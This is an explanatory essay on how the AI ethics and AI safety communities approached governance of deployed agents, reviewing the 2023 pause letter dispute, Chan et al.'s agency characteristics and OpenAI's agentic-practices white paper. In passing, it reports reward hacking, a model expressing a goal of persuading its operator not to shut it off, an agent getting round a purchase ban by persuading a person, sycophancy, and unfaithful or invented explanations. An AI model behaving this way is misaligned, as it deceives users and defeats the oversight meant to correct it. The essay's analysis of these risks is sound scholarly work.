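# Ethics and safety researchers on the governance of deployed AI agents, 2023–2026

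## The two research communities and their dispute in 2023

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts in the world with little human supervision. Since 2023, researchers have proposed ways to govern deployed agents, including methods for telling when a request comes from an agent, records of what agents have done, and rules on who pays when they cause damage. Many of the proposals came from two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, whose members spent much of 2023 arguing in public over which dangers of AI deserve attention.

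### An agent and the people behind it

If an airline cancels a flight, a chatbot can tell the stranded traveller which other flights exist, while an agent finds a seat, logs in to the booking site, pays with the traveller's card and writes to the hotel about the late arrival. Agency is a matter of degree, and an agent that asks before it pays has less of it than one that pays without asking.

Three parties are involved in the booking. The developer built the model or the agent. The deployer, perhaps a travel company, runs it as a service and decides which sites and accounts it can reach. The user is the traveller who gave the instruction. A company that builds an agent and sells it directly to travellers is both developer and deployer. If the agent books a seat to the wrong Portland, each party can plausibly blame the other two.

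Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found ethics researchers more openly concerned with harms that arise when people deal with agents, and safety researchers with agents that act on their own or deal with other agents. In this story, an ethics researcher might ask whether the traveller can contest the charge, or whether the hotel clerk knows the polite email came from software. A safety researcher might ask what the agent does if it can only get a seat in a way that nobody authorised.

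### What the two fields study, where they publish and who pays

The AI ethics community works mainly on fairness, accountability, power and the present harms of deployed systems. Many of its members call the field FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Typical subjects are bias in facial recognition, automated decisions that people cannot appeal, and algorithmic management in the workplace. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers look for the cause of a failure in the institutions around a system as well as in the code. Its two main conferences, both dating from 2018, are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society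 (AIES).

The AI safety community works mainly on making capable systems reliable and controllable, which includes reducing catastrophic risk. Roytburg and Miller begin its history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could escape human control. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned part of that worry into engineering problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of these were reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising work that is too long or too hard for a person to check. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its papers appear at the big machine-learning conferences, and much of the newest work comes out as preprints, on laboratories' websites, or on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Counts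 of collaborations based only on conference proceedings therefore miss some of them.

Funding is much harder to pin down. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of industry, philanthropic and state money on the divide as an open question. Their own funding was mixed. British public research money supported one author, and a Schmidt Sciences programme supported the other, who is also affiliated with Google DeepMind. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, has strongly influenced the safety side. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, received about €3.5 million in 2021 from the Musk Foundation, its largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Money also comes up in the complaints that Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas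 (2023) collected from both sides in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Ethics researchers described the safety side as better organised and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions. Some on the safety side disputed that any imbalance of resources existed.

Many researchers fit neither description. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mostly peer-reviewed work, found a large body of safety research on practical problems of current systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad conception of the field as preventing harm from AI in general, over a "catastrophic conception" that confines it wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the broad conception, work on biased automated decisions could also count as safety research. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some people treat alignment research, which is about fitting AI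 systems to human values, as a third camp, while others place it under ethics or safety.

### The pause letter and the reply

Relations were already poor before 2023. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI to work on safety. Aaronson said that until recently he had thought the terms AI ethics and AI safety meant nearly the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

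The dispute reached the newspapers with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute's co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Fortune, 2023). The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market.

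The letter's signatories also requested several policies, which matter more for deployed agents than the pause does. They wanted regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. They also wanted watermarks and other marks of origin on synthetic content, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes.

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four responded in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them two years earlier. But they objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to hypothetical risks and away from what companies were already doing.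 They named the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They saw the letter as a product of longtermism, the view that people in the far future count as much as people alive now, which they called a dangerous ideology.

They said companies should make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, document and disclose training data and model architectures, and be accountable for their products' outputs. They also said the people most affected, such as gig workers and the artists whose work the companies had taken, should have a say.

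One sentence in the reply applies directly to agents: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The four authors worried that describing software as though it had a mind of its own lets the company behind it escape responsibility. Safety researchers have reason to describe an agent as pursuing goals, since that is how they predict what it will do, but ethics researchers hear the same description as an excuse for whoever released it. Still, both documents included calls for synthetic content to be marked and for someone to be liable, so the two sides agreed more on the measures than on the reasons for them.

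### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Roytburg and Miller call the ethics side's standing complaint the "Distraction Argument". It holds that money, talent and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable catastrophes cannot help people whom AI systems are harming now, many of them already marginalised. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 brought the complaint to a wide audience, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* still described existential-risk discourse, meaning talk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as speculative ideology compared with job losses and bias.

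In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered the editorial by asking why we should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. The question is fair, but it does not address the point about scarce resources. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) challenged the causal claims. One version of the argument is that talk of existential risk produces hype and investment, which distract from present harm. They found a simpler explanation at least as good, namely that ChatGPT produced the investment and the investment produced the worry. However, they granted that technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could well draw attention away from current harms.

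Häggström explains why attention to AI safety could either hurt or help AI ethics. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the consequences of AI, then a gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But alarm about safety might also increase the total, and some of the increase could go to ethics. The early evidence favours the second possibility. Erich Grunewald tracked measures of attention and resources after the spring of 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained over the rest of the year, though many other events could explain the gain. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethics problems. Hoes and Gilardi, in a study reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that existential-risk narratives raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current harms.

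The two experiments, which studied individual readers, are evidence against the idea that a person who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias. They provide little evidence about which projects win grants or whose advice regulators take, which was a large part of the ethics researchers' complaint.

The two communities also disagree about how likely AI systems are to escape human control, which no study of attention can settle. If such systems are a fantasy, any money spent on them is wasted, whether or not it came out of someone else's budget, but if they are a serious possibility, it is reckless to demand that the subject be dropped. Bristow and colleagues identify the probability of these rogue agents as one of the root disagreements behind arguments about urgency, spending and good faith.

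Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, adds that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. Bristow and colleagues collected less one-sided evidence. They report that safety advocates have dismissed algorithmic harms as "pet issues" and that people have lost standing at work for raising these harms.

### Are ethics recommendations too vague to build?

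Roytburg and Miller call the complaint in the other direction the "Scoping Argument". The argument is that critiques of whole social systems produce recommendations that are hard to formalise, so they tend not to be implemented. An engineer who reads that a system should be just or inclusive, for example, does not know what to change in the training run.

This complaint has some merit, but ethics researchers have produced a good deal that engineers can use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite bias audits, model cards (short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs on different groups) and datasheets, which do a similar job for datasets. Mitchell was the lead author on model cards and Gebru on datasheets, so two of the four people who answered the pause letter had already written such tools. Many ethics researchers would also reject the complaint's premise. If the problem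 is who decides to deploy a system and who can challenge the result, the remedy may be a law or an appeals procedure, and it doesn't have to fit into a training pipeline to be useful.

Bristow and colleagues record a sharper complaint among safety researchers, who felt that critics who dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect" had not accounted for the possibility of building autonomous agents on top of them.

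### Two camps, or many

Bristow and colleagues mainly argue that the division into two camps is false. In the stereotype, one camp cares about social harm, sees the problems as social and thinks the hype unjustified, while the other cares about extinction, sees the problems as technical and believes the hype. In practice, people combine these positions in many ways. They also disagree about open-source models, whether companies gain from talk of extinction, and how much control anyone has over the course of the technology, and their answers do not sort them neatly into two camps. Security professionals, regulators, open-source developers and researchers outside the rich countries belong to neither camp. Nor do the accelerationists, who fear too much regulation more than either kind of harm and whom Häggström treats as a third pole.

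Bristow and colleagues also found that the two communities agree on a lot. Both think technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously, want robust regulation, and support many of the same policies. To keep the stereotypes from coming true, the paper recommends institutions that assign different concerns to different teams, broad collaborations, empirical tests of contested claims, processes for public input, and people willing to openly acknowledge when the other side is right.

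Some people did not want a reconciliation on these terms. In a 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, Emily Bender objected that talk of a "schism" implies the two had once been a single field, which she considered ahistorical. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some critics reject bridging altogether but believe they are a minority, based on evidence drawn heavily from press articles, blogs and social media posts. Their argument is convincing about opinions, but it leaves open whether researchers still divide into two groups when choosing co-authors.

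Proposals for cooperation predate the dispute. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called for bridges between near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that those two labels conflate several separate questions, such as how certain a harm is and how extreme it is. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons without having to settle them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggested ways in which present-day systems could contribute to existential risk. The pause letter cites that paper in the same footnote as "Stochastic Parrots".

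### Four ways to relate, and how to recognise collaboration

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify the possible relations between the fields on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Researchers try to discredit the other side |
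| Disengagement | Low | Low | Researchers leave the other side's work alone |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | Both sets of concerns stand side by side, and nobody works through the disagreements |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Researchers engage the other side's positions and build a joint problem, method or proposal |

Confrontation between the two communities can show whose evidence is taken seriously, while coexistence lets a broad coalition approach a regulator without first resolving its philosophical differences. But coexistence also lets problems that neither agenda covers go unaddressed, and it lets people use the other side's vocabulary to disguise their own aims.

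Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but under their scoring a paper can count as disengaged because it never mentions the other field or mentions it only in passing. The great majority of papers fall into this mode. A paper on detecting tampered training data, for example, may leave out the dispute because it isn't relevant to the topic.

Bridging on paper is also weaker than collaboration. A safety researcher working alone can write something that takes ethics seriously, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh confine their claims to the bridging of problems, leaving communities to sociologists and anthropologists. Four tests come closer to showing whether people from the two fields worked together in a way that lasted:

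- Repeated joint authorship. The same people from both communities, as their publications, affiliations or own statements identify them, write together more than once. This misses influence through reading, a limit that Roytburg and Miller concede for their own study of co-authors.
- A shared definition of the problem. Both sides mean the same thing by an agent and by the harm they want to prevent, and go on using that definition in later work.
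- Joint institutions. Conferences, standards groups or research programmes keep both communities involved after a given paper is finished. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is one candidate, although Roytburg and Miller observe that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.
- Proposals that serve both sets of concerns. A record of the booking agent's actions would pass if it let the traveller dispute the charge and also let an investigator find out how the agent got round a restriction. It would fail if only the developer could read it.

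## 2023: degrees of agency as a shared subject

In June 2023, less than three months after the pause letter, 22 researchers published *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at FAccT (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023). They warned the ethics community that companies were building systems that need less and less instruction from people, and urged it to anticipate the harms before those systems spread. Some of the harms they listed came from the ethics literature, and others from work on how an AI might escape human control.

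### Four characteristics

Chan and colleagues did not try to say where a program stops and an agent begins. They named four characteristics, each a matter of degree, and took a system to have more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal without a concrete specification of how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a human stepping in between.
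- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long period.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, finds related work, reads the papers, goes through the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and then searches the literature online and compiles the review itself. OpenAI's WebGPT could already do this to some extent. The user does not need to say which papers are relevant, and may not be able to.

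That last difference is underspecification. Chan and colleagues don't score the two systems on the other characteristics, but they can be compared. The system that compiles the review has to plan, because what it should read next depends on what it has already found. The two differ less clearly in goal-directedness, since engineers can also tune a search engine to improve a metric, such as how often people click on the first result. Both have low directness of impact as long as somebody reads the review before acting on it. The review system's impact would be much more direct if a hospital's software changed its dosing guidance based on the review without a doctor checking.

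Agency in this sense differs from working unattended. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product in front of them, so Chan and colleagues call them autonomous without calling them agents. They also distinguish agents from automated decision-making, such as the scoring of defendants or benefit claimants, which ethics researchers had studied for years. An agent gets a task without low-level instructions and may pursue it in an open-ended environment. David Krueger, a senior author and safety researcher, made the same distinction. He wrote in his Future of Life Institute profile that regulators need to know which systems require which oversight, and that "AI" and "automated decision-making" are both too broad as categories.

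The four characteristics have been useful but have done little to settle how to define an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) adopted them as a loose working description and declined to choose among formal definitions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) counts the paper that proposed them among recent attempts that did little to fix older definitions, which rely on undefined terms such as "goal" and "action". It prefers a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if it knew its decisions affected the world differently.

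### Harms from two literatures

Chan and colleagues begin with systemic and delayed harms, which build up from many decisions that each look unimportant. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. Ethics researchers had already written about slow harms of this kind, including environmental damage and unfair hiring. But the mechanism that most involves agency comes largely from safety researchers. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn a numerical reward, and a recommender trained this way over a long period has an incentive to change what its users want if doing so earns more reward. Krueger lists controlling such incentives among his interests in existential safety.

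The second group of harms concerns collective self-government, a community's ability to decide how to run its own affairs. People could gradually lose all power as each organisation hands a few more functions to agents to save money, with no single handover looking dangerous enough to stop. In an extreme case, a society might let a system set its taxes. Safety researchers explain that such a system would be hard to control, because designers struggle to specify the right objective and a well-trained system may still behave differently in a new environment. Political philosophers add that citizens need to know why decisions are made, which Seth Lazar calls the publicity requirement. The two arguments complement each other, because a tax system with exactly the right objective would still fail Lazar's test if nobody could explain its decisions.

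Power could also become concentrated in a few hands. The sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade use the term "coding elite" for the software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors who control the algorithms behind much of modern life. Chan and colleagues take this worry from ethics research and argue that adding computing power, data and parameters is an easier route to agency than finding new scientific ideas. Industry already dominates large-scale results, so big laboratories will probably deploy the most agentic systems and profit most from them. These systems will also let the laboratories move into work that algorithms cannot yet do, such as running a business.

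The concepts of reward hacking and instrumental goals come from safety research. In one example of reward hacking, a system trained to maximise its score in the video game CoastRunners drove its boat in circles forever instead of finishing the race. More capable models can be more prone to reward hacking because they are better at finding unforeseen ways to score. An instrumental goal, such as acquiring money, helps with many other goals. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. They warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

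Both behaviours appear under the heading "Harms yet to be identified", where the frequent references to ethics research in the rest of the discussion stop. Safety researchers had known about both for years, but nobody knew how much damage they would do in finance, health care or law.

### Audits, model cards and a ceiling on agency

The remedies are also mixed. Audits are a standard tool of ethics research, and some have pushed companies to make their systems less harmful. But auditors usually examine systems already in use, which is late for anticipating harm. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest small experiments and simulations before release. A harm that appears in a simulation deserves further study, though the absence of one proves little. They also recommend model cards, datasheets and reward reports, which document what a system appears to be optimising for.

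Other proposals would restrict what people may build or deploy. Yonadav Shavit, later of OpenAI, and others had explored limits on computing power, which could slow the growth of agency but would pose a serious risk to privacy. An "FDA for algorithms" would examine each system before release, as American regulators do with drugs. Chan and colleagues also suggest barring systems above a threshold of agency from certain sectors, such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice.

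Alan Chan, the lead author, describes a similar threshold in his profile for the Future of Life Institute, where it is clearly a safety measure. Developers would not deploy a model at all if it exceeded an agreed level of a property such as non-myopia (roughly, looking beyond the immediate step). The FAccT version covers only consequential sectors, and its precedent is a campaign by ethics researchers against using deep learning to predict criminality.

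Regulators can't use the threshold yet, because the four characteristics have no units and there is no rule for combining them. An official could not tell whether a system that plans far ahead but asks before acting exceeds it. Chan and colleagues call for metrics of agency, which regulators would need to apply the threshold.

### Agency and blame

Chan and colleagues first address the objection that talk of agents distracts from the people who are responsible, which Bender, Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors had raised against the pause letter. They cite critics who call AI agency a myth that hides human decisions and exploited labour, and say they strongly agree with these concerns. But they argue against ruling out AI agency in advance, because people who do so will not notice when they are giving up their own. They also argue that recognising AI agency need not shift blame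 away from people. When an employee harms someone, the employer can be liable for negligent hiring, and the people behind an AI agent can be responsible for it in much the same way. The paper adds that company culture and economic incentives deserve scrutiny as well as individual developers.

This is logically correct. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. She borrows three conditions for moral responsibility from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit: an agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on its judgment. She argues that AI systems do not meet the control condition, and that we should see them as the outcome of political processes in which people with conflicting goals compete. Chan and colleagues exclude moral agency from their subject, and Dai sets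 aside the purely functional use of "agent", so they have little to disagree about.

The employment comparison is weaker in practice because an employee usually has an identifiable employer, while the flight-booking agent has a developer, a deployer and a user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs responsibility for agents is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable, and that it becomes more diffuse when agents trigger one another.

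Describing AI systems as agentic may also affect whom people hold responsible for them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional robots in which people tended to hold the developers morally responsible. That is mildly reassuring, though a company defending a lawsuit may encourage a different view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that even a milder term, "algorithmic bias", can obscure the human choices behind a biased dataset. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) calls agentic AI one of the most consequential myths in the field because it makes accountability harder to see, but, like Chan and colleagues, it holds humans responsible.

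### What if the agents don't work?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, presented at the same conference a year earlier, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that researchers, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. They analysed 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down after deployment or never had the abilities their sellers claimed. In Michigan, an algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control of a superintelligent agent "extremely premature" because it presupposes that AI systems work.

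Chan and colleagues treat this mainly as an argument that companies might not adopt agents that fail. They reply that failure does little to stop deployment driven by hype and heavy investment, as repeated cycles of deployment and failure have shown, and they would welcome restrictions. Their reply is convincing, and Raji's own cases support it.

It doesn't fully answer the point about competence, but several of the harms require very little competence. A government could give up control of taxation to software that only seems capable, and a company can gain power from any product that sells. Dangerous instrumental goals, however, matter only if a system is good at pursuing them. Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category. The boat in CoastRunners scored very well but was useless at racing, so an ethics researcher could count it as a system that doesn't work, and a safety researcher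 could count it as one that works too well.

Safety assessments have since included the first complaint. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes a taxonomy of functionality problems in its chapter on malfunctions and warns about overreliance on products that don't work as promised.

### Inevitability, and what happened next

Chan and colleagues gave five reasons to expect more agentic systems: profit, military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, weak regulation, and the chance that agency emerges as models improve even if nobody designs it in. Critics call such forecasts techno-deterministic. They argue that if progress is inevitable, nobody is accountable for it and there is little reason to regulate, and that focusing on the technology draws attention away from the institutions around it.

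The reply is that someone can campaign to ban a use of AI and still study how to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails. Chan and colleagues insist that handing power to machines would be a collective human decision, and four of their five reasons are social, which helps their case. But they also expected current barriers to be "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy", which sounds much like a claim of inevitability. Their main safeguard against giving that impression is careful framing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes a related complaint, that preparing for powerful AI makes the companies' marketing more credible. Ethicists of nanotechnology faced the same complaint in the 2000s.

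Chan and colleagues thought that larger models, with more computing power and data, would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems without a major breakthrough. They did not claim that anything far beyond the systems then in development, such as Adept's ACT-1, was coming soon. ACT-1 could reportedly find and buy an item online from a single command.

They were right that AI systems would become more agentic, and if anything too cautious about the pace. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes agents such as OpenClaw that write code and carry out tasks in many steps. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which cites the FAccT paper, is about how developers supervise the software agents they already use. The prediction that companies would deploy agents before removing the obstacles also seems right, since *Agents of Chaos* reports that today's agents lack verifiable identity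 and reliable authentication. However, wide deployment does not show that the slower harms, such as people losing collective control of their government, have arrived.

### Who wrote it, and for whom

Fourteen of the 22 authors worked at Cambridge. The rest were at Mila (an AI institute in Quebec), the Université de Montréal, McGill, Berkeley, Toronto and the University of Western Ontario. At least eight had ties to organisations concerned with AI safety or existential risk. Krueger says in his profile that the primary goal of his work is to increase existential safety, and Chan says in his that he thinks artificial general intelligence has a better than 30 per cent chance of arriving before 2035. Adrian Weller appears in the Future of Life Institute's list of existential safety researchers, and John Burden worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Center for Human-Compatible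 AI (CHAI) announced the paper as the work of its own Micah Carroll and three former interns.

Shalaleh Rismani has the clearest record of work in ethics. In 2023 she also published a taxonomy of harms, *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, at AIES with Renee Shelby and others. But the FAccT paper does not list her among the eleven major contributors to its writing or the three contributors to its direction and framing, Chan, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj.

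The people thanked for comments came from a wider circle, including Thomas Gilbert, who worked on reward reports, and Fernando Diaz, who wrote a 2016 paper with Kate Crawford and Solon Barocas on the ethics of autonomous experimentation. Lazar was also thanked, and his MINT Lab lists his keynotes at both an algorithmic fairness workshop and an AI safety forum.

Chan acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation, and Yawen Duan acknowledged funding from Longview Philanthropy. All three funders are closely tied to effective altruism. Weller and Katherine Collins had research fellowships, scholarships and other academic funding.

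The paper is written for the FATE community and does not discuss human extinction among its harms. A suspicious reader could see it as a safety agenda that omits its most controversial motive. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it co-optation when one community borrows the other's concerns without meaningfully changing its own methods, priorities or commitments. By that standard the paper does reasonably well. It makes a separate causal argument about concentrated power, takes ethics researchers' objections seriously and includes their tools among its remedies. Chan's profile at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists bridging safety and ethics among his interests. Still, people with safety backgrounds did much of the framing, so the paper was better at connecting the two communities' problems than at bringing the communities together.

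Timaite and Castelle (2025) directly challenged the 2023 paper in *Agents without Agency*, presented at the ethics conference AIES. They reject the idea that an AI system has agency to any degree. They argue, drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, that people attribute agency to one another, depending on the observer, the setting and who can be called to account. They conclude that "increasing agency" is nonsensical as a measurement and useful to any firm that wants to avoid blame. They also point out that researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since cited and echoed the 2023 paper, including in OpenAI's December 2023 account of "agenticness".

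Their criticism applies more to the word than to what Chan and colleagues were trying to measure. Whether a court or a customer treats software as an agent is indeed a social matter. But an investigator can establish how much instruction the literature-review system needs, and whether anyone checks its work before a hospital acts on it, without calling the system an agent.

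## December 2023: OpenAI's practices for agentic systems

Six months after the FAccT paper, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper on what people should do to keep AI agents from causing harm. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested seven practices and hoped that developers, deployers and users would agree on who should follow which. OpenAI had a direct interest in the answer because its Assistants API already let other companies use GPT-4 to build products that could use tools, for example to run code.

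### Agenticness

Like Chan and colleagues, whom they cite for the usage, the OpenAI authors treat agency as something a system has more or less of. They call it "agenticness", and a system has more of it the better it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" while people supervise it little. It has four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a person, and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts questions into those two subjects.
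- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system can succeed. They may involve several fields, many parties, long periods or outside tools. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based phone menu.
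- Independent execution is how far the system reliably achieves its goals with little human intervention. A car that can drive itself in some conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

OpenAI's independent execution largely overlaps with directness of impact in Chan and colleagues' list, and its environmental complexity includes their long-term planning. The larger difference is that OpenAI's components mostly measure how well a system handles difficult work, whereas Chan and colleagues described how it gets its instructions and affects the world. An agent that can make purchases but handles difficult tasks poorly could therefore score high on their list and low on OpenAI's.

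Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance on a given task, but their definition includes how reliably a system reaches its goals, which makes the two hard to separate. They also distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation and human-like appearance, and generally assume that people set the system's goals. This partly answers the complaint by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors about software being described as though it had a mind of its own.

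### The plane ticket to Japan

A user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Shavit and colleagues point out that several parties could have prevented the purchase. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval. The user could have declined to let a system known for mistakes make purchases, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the sale. Each can therefore blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

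For this last point, "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" cites ethics research, including a 2023 FAccT paper by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh on accountability in algorithmic supply chains. It also cites Madeleine Clare Elish on "moral crumple zones", her term for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. A human entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, so the agent should never be the only party held accountable. Because the principle covers only uncompensated harm, a full refund from the airline would settle the matter. The word "direct" excludes harms that build up across many systems, which the paper treats separately. The paper cites a standard work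 on the economics of tort law for its reasoning that a party that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. From 2024, the legal doctrines that could put the principle into practice became a separate subject of research.

Shavit and colleagues want society to agree in advance on baseline practices for each party, so that after a harm, investigators can look for whoever departed from them. This works well if the deployer skipped a required confirmation step. But if everyone followed the baseline and the agent still bought an unwanted ticket, the baseline does not identify who should answer for the loss, even though their principle is that somebody must. They admit that they do not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

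Roles also overlap. If a company builds a scheduling assistant on the Assistants API, OpenAI is the developer and the two companies share the role of deployer. Shavit and colleagues leave aside how they should divide the duties, but add that the right division depends on the setting. A doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more responsibility than a consumer who downloads one as an app.

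### The seven practices

The practices largely leave out how developers should train models. Shavit and colleagues argue that training methods change too quickly for fixed rules, and that no developer can yet guarantee how a model will behave. As a result, deployers, who run the agents, must do much of the work. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) assigned one practice mainly to developers and most of the others mainly to deployers.

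The deployer or the user should evaluate whether an agent is suitable for the task by testing whether it works reliably in the conditions it will meet. This is difficult because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. One deployer building an agent to troubleshoot Amazon's cloud service tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. But an agent could pass all those tests and still fail to put the steps together. Shavit and colleagues see few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use, and even that will miss rare events.

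Because tests miss some problems, "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommends that deployers also limit what an agent can do and require the user's approval for high-stakes actions, such as large, irreversible payments. In the cheesecake example, asking the user to confirm the flight to Japan would have prevented the mistake. Deployers should rule out some actions altogether, perhaps including control of weapons, and they can make an agent pause periodically until a person reauthorises it. However, people who have to approve many actions quickly tend to approve everything. A capable agent might also get round a ban, for example by emailing a person and persuading them to buy something it cannot buy itself.

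Developers are mainly responsible for an agent's default behaviours, although deployers can shape them through the instructions they give the model. An agent should assume that users would rather not spend money, prefer the least disruptive way of reaching a goal, and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Much of this comes from safety research, including Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' work on avoiding side effects and Stuart Russell's argument that machines should be uncertain about human goals. But an agent that asks too many questions is tiresome and may collect sensitive information. Even an agent that knows the user better may pursue the wrong objective, because some models tell people what they seem to want to hear. A developer may also never have intended its model to power the agent, which makes it unclear who is responsible for giving the user sensible defaults.

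Legibility requires the deployer to show users what the agent is doing and why. Language models can write out a chain of thought, working through a problem in text before they act. A user who saw the agent planning a flight could step in. But experiments had already shown that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write out, and an agent may produce thousands of words for each action. Asking it to explain itself afterwards is likely to produce an invented account. Shavit and colleagues also recommend a ledger of actions, which covers more of the agent's activity than approvals do and hardly slows it down. Users read the ledger after the agent has acted, so actions that are only logged should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

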